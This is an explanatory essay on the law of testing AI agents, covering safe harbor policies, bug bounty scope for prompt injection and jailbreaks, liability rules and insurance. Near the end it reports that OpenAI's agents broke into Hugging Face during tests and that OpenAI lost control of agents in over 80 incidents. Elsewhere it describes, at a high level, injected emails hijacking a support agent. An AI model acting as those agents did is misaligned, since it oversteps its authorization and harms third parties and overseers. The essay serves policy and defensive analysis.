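Some people think that these requirements protect companies more than the public, because a company with poor security has a strong reason to refuse a test, which leaves its customers exposed to criminals who don't ask permission. In Computer Weekly, Sabeen Malik of Rapid7 argues that as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, defenders need to run automated tests at machine speed, which the British law of 1990 wasn't designed for. Rapid7 sells security products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

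The McKinsey case gives this view some support. Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. An unsupervised agent found it in an afternoon for $20. If criminals had found it first, McKinsey and its clients would have been much worse off than they were after CodeWall's test.

The argument is convincing about bystanders. Nobody could have asked all 57,000 account holders, let alone every client mentioned in a chat, and requiring their permission would end live testing. The argument is much less convincing about the deployer. CodeWall could have emailed McKinsey before the test to ask whether Lilli was in scope. McKinsey answered CodeWall's report within a day, and nothing suggests that a short wait would have mattered for a flaw that had been there for two years.

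Asking permission also matters more when tests are cheap. At $20 a run, an agent could probe a thousand companies for $20,000. If one run in 200 damaged something, about five companies would be harmed by tests they never ordered. The people who decide that the public interest justifies those runs would often be selling the agent.

An owner may refuse permission or not reply. While Cline left Adnan Khan's report unanswered, its users had an interest in someone acting sooner. But a tester who can't get permission can often work on a copy, as Khan did, use only their own accounts, or take their suspicions to a regulator or a coordinating body such as CERT/CC. These options reveal less than a full attack, and may reveal very little about a service that runs only on a company's own servers and gives outsiders no accounts.

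Lilli was nearly such a service, but even there CodeWall could have reported a problem before attacking anything. The public technical documentation apparently showed that 22 of Lilli's more than 200 connection points required no login. Reporting that alone might not have led McKinsey to the SQL flaw, but it would have given the firm good reason to close all 22, as it did on the day it answered CodeWall.

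## What safe harbor policies protect

According to its founder, CodeWall asked McKinsey for safe harbor only after its agent had broken into Lilli. A company can spare testers that problem by publicly promising, before any testing starts, not to punish or sue them. If the retailer published such a promise on its website, testers it had never heard of would have permission to start probing the support agent right away.

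A safe harbor policy usually combines several promises, but a company can make some without the others, so the protection depends on the policy's wording.

### The promises and their conditions

GitHub has an unusually explicit safe harbor for people who look for flaws in its own services. It promises not to take legal action or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its rules. Covering accidental violations matters to anyone who tests an agent, because one unexpected tool call could otherwise end the protection.

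GitHub also declares that research within its policy is "authorized" under US hacking law. This declaration probably protects researchers more than the promise not to sue, because it also removes most of the basis for a criminal charge.

The tester may also need a waiver of the terms of service. AI companies' usage rules often ban attempts to get around a model's restrictions, which is what many testers do. Without a waiver, a tester with permission under the security policy could still be in breach of contract. *Safe Harbor*, a disclose.io template that any company can copy, exempts testers from terms that would interfere with their research.

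A company can also close the tester's account, which takes seconds and doesn't require a lawyer. A researcher who needs the account for other work may be more likely to lose it than to be sued, yet many safe harbors don't mention account closure.

In return, the tester accepts conditions, most of which apply the norm of least exploitation. The tester usually also has to report the flaw privately and may not demand money for it. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI's first bounty program, in April 2023, denied safe harbor to anyone who used extortion or threats.

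The company usually decides whether a tester met the conditions. GitHub reserves the sole right to judge whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, although it counts asking first strongly in the tester's favor. Anthropic protects testers who made a good-faith effort "in our sole determination". Read strictly, these terms let a company decide whether to keep its promise after it has seen how embarrassing the finding is. A company that sued an honest tester would scare off others, so the promise is probably worth more than its wording suggests. But the fear of losing testers may not restrain a company facing a scandal, when the tester most needs protection.

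### From security flaws to AI behavior

Companies first wrote safe harbors for conventional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. OpenAI's 2023 bounty excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses, according to TechTarget. Later that year, Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt injections that a victim can't see and change the victim's account. It excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) used only in the tester's own session.

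*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported any harmful output. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of a process for appealing a suspension.

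The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check those cases. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and coauthor of the paper, who investigated what he called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

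A promise not to sue would not have helped Southen, so Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbors. The legal one contains much the same promises as GitHub's, but the company would no longer be the only judge of good faith. This safe harbor would also cover any behavior the company's usage rules prohibit, not just security flaws.

The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, and it would restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might be against its interests.

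A researcher's attack looks just like a criminal's. To tell them apart, Longpre and colleagues suggest that a company could let universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance, and hold each organization responsible for misuse by the people it approved. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans before they start. If the company flagged an account, it could check the account's activity against the plan, and an independent reviewer could hear any appeal within, say, 30 days.

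Registration would suit agent testing. The retailer's tester could tell the AI company which account will receive 50 injections and on which afternoon, so that the company doesn't cut off the retailer's service during the test.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group again led by Longpre, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs with a broad scope and a safe harbor, and a shared system for sending each report to every company it affects. Sharing reports matters for agents because many deployers rent the same model. If the retailer's tester finds wording that reliably misleads the model, hundreds of other shops may have the same problem.

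Developers have changed some of their policies since the first paper. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the wording still left some doubt about what it covered. In 2026 OpenAI opened the bounty program that covers hijacked agents. Anthropic has kept the sole-discretion wording that the paper criticized. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it summarizes the 2024 review, so it doesn't show whether protection had improved since then.

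### HackerOne's standard wording

HackerOne runs bounty programs for other organizations. In January, it announced a safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt unchanged (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it did so because the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

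HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". If an agent cancels the wrong order without being attacked, that would count as an unintended outcome, though many security policies wouldn't cover it. A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue or report testers, and exempts them from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". The statement doesn't specifically mention account suspensions, but the exemption should give a suspended tester grounds to complain.

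The statement protects testing only on AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The retailer rents its agent's model, so even if it adopted the statement, the company that provides the model could still suspend the tester or the retailer for breaking the model's usage rules. HackerOne advises testers to ask first about unclear cases like this one.

Adopting the statement doesn't change a program's scope either, as HackerOne explains in its guidance. If the retailer's scope lists its website but not its support agent, a tester who attacks the agent is still outside the scope, even though HackerOne displays an AI safe harbor badge on the retailer's page. A company that adopts the statement should add its agents to the scope by name or remove the badge.

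If someone else sues a tester who then asks for help, the statement commits the company to taking steps to make it known that the research was in good faith, as far as it has that information. The announcement describes this as "supporting researchers if third parties pursue claims", but the company doesn't promise to pay for a lawyer. A letter from the retailer could still help a tester in court. GitHub makes a similar promise and specifically rules out defending or indemnifying anyone.

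HackerOne's position on who judges good faith is better for testers than most. Its guidance says that a company should not be the sole judge of a tester's good faith and may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to best practices. However, it is unclear how much a tester could rely on these rules, because they are not in the statement that the company adopts and HackerOne names nobody to settle a dispute.

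The statement also leaves a gap for failed attacks, because it covers research "reported to us while this program is active" and a tester whose 50 probes all fail has no flaw to report. One of those probes might still have upset a customer, so sending the retailer a short report anyway would be prudent.

New HackerOne programs get the older safe harbor for security research by default, but each company has to switch on the AI version. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but in the May 2026 record of its bounty policy, the AI safe harbor field is blank and Anthropic's own clause appears instead. Anthropic had therefore apparently not adopted the standard wording by then.

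### What developers offer people who test agents

OpenAI's program is the most clearly designed for agents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex among the products covered, with a top reward of $7,500. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, researchers must use their own test accounts as the victims, as the Gemini calendar researchers did.

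Microsoft spreads its terms over several documents. Its *Bounty Program Guidelines* treat good-faith research within the rules as authorized and refer testers to a separate legal safe harbor.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on agents in scope | Injections that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Getting past the limits of an AI system, including its standing instructions |
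| Out of scope | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, harmful output and false answers | Extracting training data or a model's weights |
| Whose accounts | The tester's own test accounts | The tester's own | The tester's own, or those they have explicit permission to test |
| When to stop | Before any real account is at risk | After the minimum proof | After the first proof, or on reaching anyone else's data |
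| What the company promises | A safe harbor for security and some academic safety research, as of 2024 | No legal action, if Anthropic finds good faith | A legal safe harbor for good-faith testing |

Google's 2023 rules covered injections that change a victim's account, but SecurityWeek reports that its newer AI bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Google says the bounty is for security vulnerabilities and abuse, so it may still pay for an injection that affects a victim's account, but not for one that only gets the model to follow its instructions. Google also warns that it can't authorize tests of Google-branded services run by vendors or partners.

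Most of these terms depend on a distinction between the text a model produces and the actions a system takes. That distinction works reasonably well for a chatbot, but an agent's output causes its actions. The same sentence in an email might make the support agent write something rude, which is a content problem, or issue a refund, which is a security problem. The tester can't always tell which will happen until the agent has processed the email.

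The distinction between vulnerabilities and jailbreaks affects protection as well as rewards. Anthropic's safe harbor covers efforts to find vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", and the policy excludes jailbreaks from the program. Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks to a separate address, so it is unlikely to sue someone who does, but it has not clearly promised to protect people who test for them.

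None of the three policies includes a clear promise to keep a tester's account open. Anthropic's clause mentions only legal action. Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt attacks even when they are part of a valid test, and to respond to anything that appears malicious, "regardless of intent". This is reasonable because Microsoft has to stop real attacks quickly, but it could easily add a promise to review any resulting suspension afterwards.

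A tester also has little recourse if Microsoft breaks its promise. The bounty terms cap any claim for damages related to the program at $100 and require arbitration for most disputes with Americans.

### The EU's code of practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models, those that could pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

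Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. This combines the two kinds of protection that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

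The ban on technical retaliation goes further than any of the bounty terms in the table. But it protects only evaluators a company has given access to under its published criteria, and it applies only to the developer's model. It doesn't protect someone who probes the retailer's support agent without an invitation, even if the agent runs on a model that the code covers. The retailer hasn't signed the code and doesn't have to.

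### Claims that a company can't waive

All these policies have a limit that better wording can't remove:

1. A company can waive only the claims that belong to it.
2. A test of a live agent can injure people outside the company, and some of them will have claims of their own.
3. A safe harbor therefore leaves those people's claims standing.

GitHub states in its policy that it can't bind third parties, who may sue or call the police. But a company can sometimes persuade others to promise not to take legal action. When a report affects another company's service, GitHub shares details from it only if that company first makes this promise in writing. GitHub also withholds the tester's name unless the tester agrees to share it, though it warns that a court could order it to disclose more.

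The retailer could use the same method with its payment and email companies, since it already has contracts with them. Doing so with thousands of customers would be impractical, and courts might well refuse to enforce a waiver in the retailer's terms of service.

The second premise depends on the design of the test. If the tester owns every account the agent can reach, no customer can be injured and the limit has no practical effect. The rule that testers use only their own accounts protects them as well as the customers, because it prevents the claims that the safe harbor doesn't cover. A policy for a live agent should state this rule first. It should also tell testers which of the agent's tools can reach other people, because an outsider can't find out without trying them.

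Some injured people may never learn that they have a claim. HackerOne tells companies that a clear authorization may help them distinguish a tester's access from a data breach that privacy law requires them to report. If a tester saw one order for a few seconds and deleted it, it may be reasonable not to alarm the customer. But the retailer would make that decision, and it would rather not notify customers. A fair safe harbor would commit the company to telling people when a test has exposed anything sensitive about them, even if the law doesn't require it.

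### Careless, malicious and automated testers

A published safe harbor promise could attract people who shouldn't be testing. A criminal might break in, look for something to steal, and claim to be a researcher if caught.

Safe harbor conditions deal fairly well with people who falsely claim to be testers. Longpre and colleagues stress that protection depends on what a person did, which someone can check afterwards, not on who they say they are. A tester who copied customer data or never reported the flaw would fail that check. Some companies also make honest testers easier to recognize. Anthropic, for example, requires bounty hunters to sign up with a HackerOne email address and mark their requests with their HackerOne name.

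Careless testers are a more serious problem, because a promise that covers accidents also protects some careless testers by design. GitHub can fairly accept that risk for its own systems, but not for third parties. No safe harbor can accept it for them anyway, because they keep their own legal claims. This limit makes a safe harbor less useful to testers, but it also gives them a reason to be careful with other people.

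Automation makes mistakes more numerous. Suppose the retailer's safe harbor attracts 200 testers, each tester sends 50 probes, and each probe has a 0.2% chance of affecting a real customer. Each tester has about a 90% chance of affecting nobody and can reasonably claim to be careful, but together they send 10,000 probes and affect customers about 20 times. With AI agents doing the testing, 200 testers could appear within a day.

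Reports already appear to be surging. SecurityWeek says that AI-assisted reports have overwhelmed some organizations and that the Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting new ones for a time. Microsoft paid bounties to 562 researchers in the latest year, up from 344, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*. These figures show that companies have more reports to read, but they don't measure whether testers are doing more damage.

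The companies' replies are mostly about reports too. Microsoft may suspend people who submit large numbers of findings that no human has checked. Microsoft and Anthropic both prohibit tools that generate heavy traffic. This protects their servers but wouldn't necessarily protect the retailer's customers, since 10,000 emails spread over a month is not heavy traffic. A safe harbor for a live agent also needs to limit the number of attempts, both for each tester and in total. Better still, the retailer could give outside testers a copy of the agent to attack, and let them try an attack on the live agent only after it has worked on the copy.

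Vetting applicants limits the number of testers more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) was open only to approved applicants and offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get the model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. In early 2026, Microsoft limited one of its Copilot bounties to participants in a hacking event. Such programs suit tests that could do serious harm, because the company knows who the testers are and can supervise them.

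The drawback is that the company chooses its own critics. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help applicants, and that some never got an answer. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI can direct work within its network of outside testers as it likes, and some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Letting universities approve researchers would make the choice more independent, but it would do little for skilled hobbyists with no university affiliation.

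### Whether protection changes what testers do

Supporters of safe harbors argue that people without protection still test, but do so secretly and keep their findings to themselves. This is plausible, and there is some evidence that fear changes behavior. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers delayed publication or shared findings only with close contacts. They also describe an incentive to choose milder subjects, such as attacks that produce text instead of attacks on a model's use of tools. If that is common, the lack of protection discourages research on agents in particular.

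The evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who had an interest in better access. But the sample left out people whom the legal risk had deterred altogether, so it could understate the problem. The paper also cites a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared its owner, Elon Musk, would sue them. They were doing a different kind of research, and X has an unusual reputation for suing its critics.

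Even if threats deter research, a promise of safe harbor may not bring it back. Researchers may not have read the policy, may not trust it, or may care more about the reward. The growth in Microsoft's bounties can't establish whether such promises work, because better AI tools arrived over the same period. Longpre and colleagues themselves call for more empirical work on the trade-offs.

HackerOne is well placed to study some of the effects of its AI safe harbor. Companies adopt it at different times, so HackerOne could compare the reports each company receives before and after adoption with those at companies that haven't adopted it. It would also need to ask the companies how many tests affected real customers, because a safe harbor that brings in more useful reports might also lead to more accidents.

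## Who pays when a test does harm

A safe harbor can keep the retailer from suing a tester, but it doesn't compensate a customer whose address the test exposed. Deciding who should pay that customer involves three questions that are easy to confuse:

1. Who suffers the loss first?
2. Who is legally liable for it?
3. Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

When a test does harm, the loss can fall on three different parties. Liability rules do the most good when they move the loss to whoever could have prevented it cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider.

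### One bad night for the support agent

Suppose the retailer pays a tester $15,000 to find out whether emails can make its live support agent issue refunds. The rules of engagement require the tester to check the agent's log after each attempt. Instead, the tester's program sends 50 emails overnight, each asking for one cent. In 40 cases the agent looks up the wrong customer's order, refunds the whole purchase, which averages $150, and sends that customer a confirmation containing a different customer's home address.

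The retailer loses $6,000 in refunds and spends another $10,000 investigating the incident and notifying customers. The law generally lets people recover money they paid by mistake, but pursuing 40 customers for $150 each would probably cost more than it brought in. Forty people lose some privacy. One of them, who had moved to escape a stalker, spends $8,000 to move again.

| Loss | Who suffers it first | Who is most likely to be liable | Who could have prevented it most cheaply |
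|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 in wrong refunds | The retailer | The tester, for breaking the rules of engagement | The retailer, with a $1 limit on test refunds |
| $10,000 for investigation and notices | The retailer | The tester, up to any limit in the contract | The retailer, with a database of invented customers |
| $8,000 for moving | The customer | The retailer, and perhaps the tester | The retailer, with the same database |

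An engineer at the retailer could have set up both precautions in perhaps a day or two. The tester could have read the log after the first email, which would have limited the damage to one refund and one address. The AI company could have trained a model that made fewer mistakes, but at far greater cost and without knowing what the retailer's database let the agent retrieve. The retailer could therefore probably have prevented the first mistake at the lowest cost, and the tester could probably have done the same for the other 39.

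### Claims against the retailer, the tester and the AI company

The customer who moved has the strongest claim against the retailer, which held the address, controlled the database and ordered the test. In the EU, data protection law lets people claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The other 39 customers would find it harder to get compensation in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people can't claim damages in federal court for a mere risk of future harm.

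The customer has no contract with the tester, so they would have to prove that the tester owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a loss that the law recognizes. This is a negligence claim, and skipping the log checks is good evidence of carelessness. But the cost of moving might count as a purely financial loss, and many US courts reject negligence claims for such losses, with exceptions that vary by state.

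The claim against the AI company is the weakest. The company didn't order the test, and it may well have warned its business customers about prompt injection. The customer would have to show that a reasonable developer would have built a safer model or given a clearer warning.

In California, none of these defendants could avoid liability by arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. The rule would also apply to a tester whose own AI agent ran the probes and wrote to a stranger. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else. The tester could therefore argue that the retailer should never have connected the test to real customers' records.

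### What contracts can settle

Contracts mostly determine how the retailer, the tester and the AI company divide a loss among themselves. The clauses that matter most are indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from certain claims, and liability caps, which limit how much one party can owe another.

If the retailer pays the customer $8,000, its losses total $24,000. A contract that caps the tester's liability at the $15,000 fee would leave the retailer with at least $9,000 of that, even though the tester broke the rules. Caps at the fee are common because few testers would risk their whole business for one job. The retailer could ask for a higher cap on losses that involve customers' data, but the tester would probably charge more.

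An AI company's terms of service often cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A retailer that pays $500 a month could then recover at most $6,000, even if a fault in the model caused all the damage. The retailer usually can't negotiate these terms, so it should expect to pay for nearly all the damage its agent does.

The retailer could also indemnify the tester, which means promising to cover any claim that a customer brings against a tester who stayed within the scope. This is fair because the retailer chose what the agent can do, and it gives the tester a financial reason to follow the rules. In the example, the tester skipped the log checks, so they would probably lose this protection.

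A promise to pay is worth only as much as the person making it can afford. If a freelance tester with $30,000 in the bank signs an indemnity for $10 million, the retailer will never collect most of it.

The retailer's terms with its customers protect it even less reliably. Some of the exposed addresses may belong to people who received a gift from a customer. Those people never accepted the terms, and the retailer cannot waive their claims in either a contract or a safe harbor.

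### Negligence and the Hand formula

Whether someone was negligent depends on which precautions were worth taking. Judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide this in 1947, in an American case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss without it, and L is the size of the loss.

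Suppose a much larger retailer could spend $40,000 on a separate database of invented customers for its tests. Without it, there is a 1% chance that a test will expose millions of records and cause $10 million of damage. The expected loss is:

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

The precaution costs less than that, so a company that leaves it out is negligent under the formula. L includes bystanders' losses as well as the company's own, so the company can't defend itself by showing that the precaution wasn't worth $40,000 to the company alone.

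This calculation assumes that the database would remove the whole risk. If it removed only part, the comparison should use the part it removed.

| Share of the risk removed | Expected loss avoided | Is omitting the $40,000 precaution negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | Yes |
| 60% | $60,000 | Yes |
| 40% | $40,000 | Borderline |
| 20% | $20,000 | No |

The order of precautions matters too. If a $2,000 rule on the mail server would remove 90% of the risk, the company should adopt it first. That leaves only $10,000 of expected loss, which is too little to justify spending $40,000 on the database.

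The formula shows what to argue about but doesn't supply the numbers, and courts rarely do the arithmetic. They ask what a reasonable person would have done, often looking at common practice and published guidance. For example, Australia's advice on test environments isn't binding, but a tester who ignored it might have to explain why in court.

Defendants usually aren't liable for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Often nobody could have predicted an agent's exact action, but courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. After *Agents of Chaos* and the incidents of July 2026, a professional tester would struggle to argue that they couldn't have foreseen an agent contacting strangers or revealing their data.

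### Whether live testing should carry strict liability

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, where a serious risk remains whatever precautions people take. Lawmakers could extend it to live tests of AI agents.

One reason for strict liability is that customers have trouble getting the evidence. The retailer and the tester have the logs, the test's scope and their emails to each other. A customer who has to prove negligence needs that evidence and probably an expert to explain it, which would cost far more than an $8,000 claim is worth. Under strict liability, the customer only has to show that the test caused the loss.

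Strict liability also affects how many tests people run. Suppose a live test is worth $15,000 to the retailer, but even a careful version would cause an expected $20,000 of harm to customers. Courts usually judge how carefully someone acted and seldom ask whether they should have acted at all. A careful retailer would therefore probably pay nothing under a negligence rule, and would run the test. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for all the harm, so it would expect to lose $5,000 and would call off the test.

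The main argument against strict liability is that tests also benefit people who don't pay for them. Finding a flaw in one company's agent may protect every company that rents the same model. If the retailer's test also prevented $30,000 of harm at other shops, its total benefit would be $45,000, more than the $20,000 of harm expected from it. Strict liability would still stop the test, because the retailer gets only $15,000 of that benefit. Small testers might also give up this work, while criminals would continue their attacks.

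The comparison with blasting is also weak, because testers can remove nearly all the risk to strangers by taking precautions such as using only their own accounts or emptying the cold store first.

Strict liability that applied only to tests would also reward companies for not testing. A retailer would pay if a careful tester exposed a customer's address, but might pay nothing if a criminal later exposed the same address through a flaw that nobody had looked for. A better rule would make the deployer compensate customers for harm from a flaw in its agent, whoever triggered it, so that not testing brought no legal advantage. The deployer could still recover money from a tester who had been careless or gone outside the test's scope.

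### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of loss caused by defective products, without proof of fault. It covers products that go on the market or into service after December 8, 2026, a date the EU clarified in a correction in May. A 1985 directive still governs older products, so two identical agents could fall under different laws if one went into service in November 2026 and the other in late December.

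The European Union's new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. According to its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a provider of AI systems counts as a manufacturer. The retailer might count as one too, because the definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use. If both are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

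Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain losses.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A customer becomes ill from food that the cold-store agent let spoil | Yes |
| A customer develops a medically recognized psychological illness | Yes |
| An agent ruins a customer's private property | Yes, but not the defective product itself |
| An agent deletes a customer's private photos | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
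| An agent deletes files that a customer also uses for work | No |
| The retailer pays wrong refunds | No |
| A stranger learns a customer's address | Not by itself |

Almost everything that went wrong with the support agent that night therefore falls outside the directive. The retailer is a company, and its lost refunds are a purely financial loss. Customers whose addresses were exposed have to rely on data protection law. The customer who moved could use the directive only if the episode also caused an injury it covers, such as a recognized psychological illness. They might then recover the cost of moving, but they would have to persuade a court that the move was a consequence of the illness.

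Suppose instead that the retailer also prints mugs, and that a tester's email makes the retailer's agent delete the only copy of a customer's family photos. The customer has to show that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Poor cybersecurity can be a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer then has to prove otherwise.

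Although the tester wrote the email, under Article 13 a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. Without this rule, the customer might have to find and sue a tester who is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The manufacturer is better placed to pursue the tester, and it could have fixed the defect. Once it has paid the customer, it can seek to recover the money from the tester under national law. Article 15 prevents the manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes the customer.

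This doesn't make manufacturers liable for everything that testers do. If someone used an administrator's stolen password to delete the photos from a well-protected system, the customer might not be able to show a defect. The customer's own carelessness can reduce the award. If the retailer restores the photos from a backup for free, the customer normally has no financial loss to claim.

Manufacturers have another defense if scientific knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove it in some cases. It would be a weak defense against a claim about prompt injection, because the whole industry knows about injection and the defense doesn't cover known flaws that nobody could fix.

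### OpenAI, Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached internal data and credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Instead of suing, its chief executive asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

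On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27.

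Foreseeability is central here too. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI has conceded part of this point, writing in its own report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the break-in. But missing a warning that is clear in hindsight doesn't prove that the company was negligent beforehand.

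OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case was still pending in early December, and no ruling on the claims had been reported.

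California wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, along with repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would come to only $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations very differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled. Even so, the court orders and the claim on profits probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. Penalties go to public funds, so a win for California might not pay for any of Hugging Face's repairs.

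A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in September. It argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and seeks a court order against further unauthorized access, according to Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group says the incident diverted its work and resources. OpenAI calls that suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Alabama has also opened an investigation, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

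### What happened to Coalfire's testers

Sometimes the tester is the first to suffer a loss. In 2019, Sheriff Chad Leonard arrested two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, in an Iowa courthouse. Their lawyer, Martin Diaz, writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026) that six officers had already confirmed the men's story and told them they could go, but that Leonard then arrived and decided in less than a minute to jail them.

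Prosecutors charged the two with felony burglary, reduced the charges to misdemeanors and eventually dropped them. Leonard insisted that only he could authorize such a test at the courthouse, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

DeMercurio and Wynn sued Leonard and the county. On January 21, 2026, the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000, which is about $47,000 a year for each man since the arrest, before legal fees. Their *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. Settlements don't normally decide such questions, but few counties would pay so much to end a case they were sure of winning.

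Each of the three questions has a different answer in this case. The testers suffered the loss, and the county and its sheriff settled the claim. But the state court administration, which had hired the testers, could probably have prevented the arrest most easily by telling one senior county official about the test. It had kept the test from law enforcement to make the results realistic. EU bank tests manage the same problem by letting a few people know. Diaz adds that the testers couldn't hold the court administration liable because state law gives it immunity.

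Someone who tests AI agents is less likely to be confronted by police in person, but a supplier could mistake the test for a crime and call them. Before starting, the tester should get written permission that identifies who owns each system, and a phone number that someone will answer during the test. The contract should also require the client to pay the tester's legal costs if another system's owner objects to work the client approved.

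### What insurers cover and exclude

Companies often buy several kinds of insurance that could apply to a failed test. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays claims over mistakes in a firm's work. Cyber insurance usually pays for investigating a breach, notifying customers and defending lawsuits. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damage to property.

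Insurers have moved in opposite directions on AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' policies, which could remove cover for nearly any claim connected with AI. By contrast, the cyber insurer Coalition added wording in 2024 that expressly covers some security failures caused by AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering insurance through the Lloyd's of London market against losses from AI systems that perform badly.

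Many older policies don't mention AI, so the insurer and the customer may not discover that they disagree about coverage until after a loss. A company can't assume that its insurance covers or excludes an agent, so it has to read its own policy, including any exclusions the insurer added at the last renewal.

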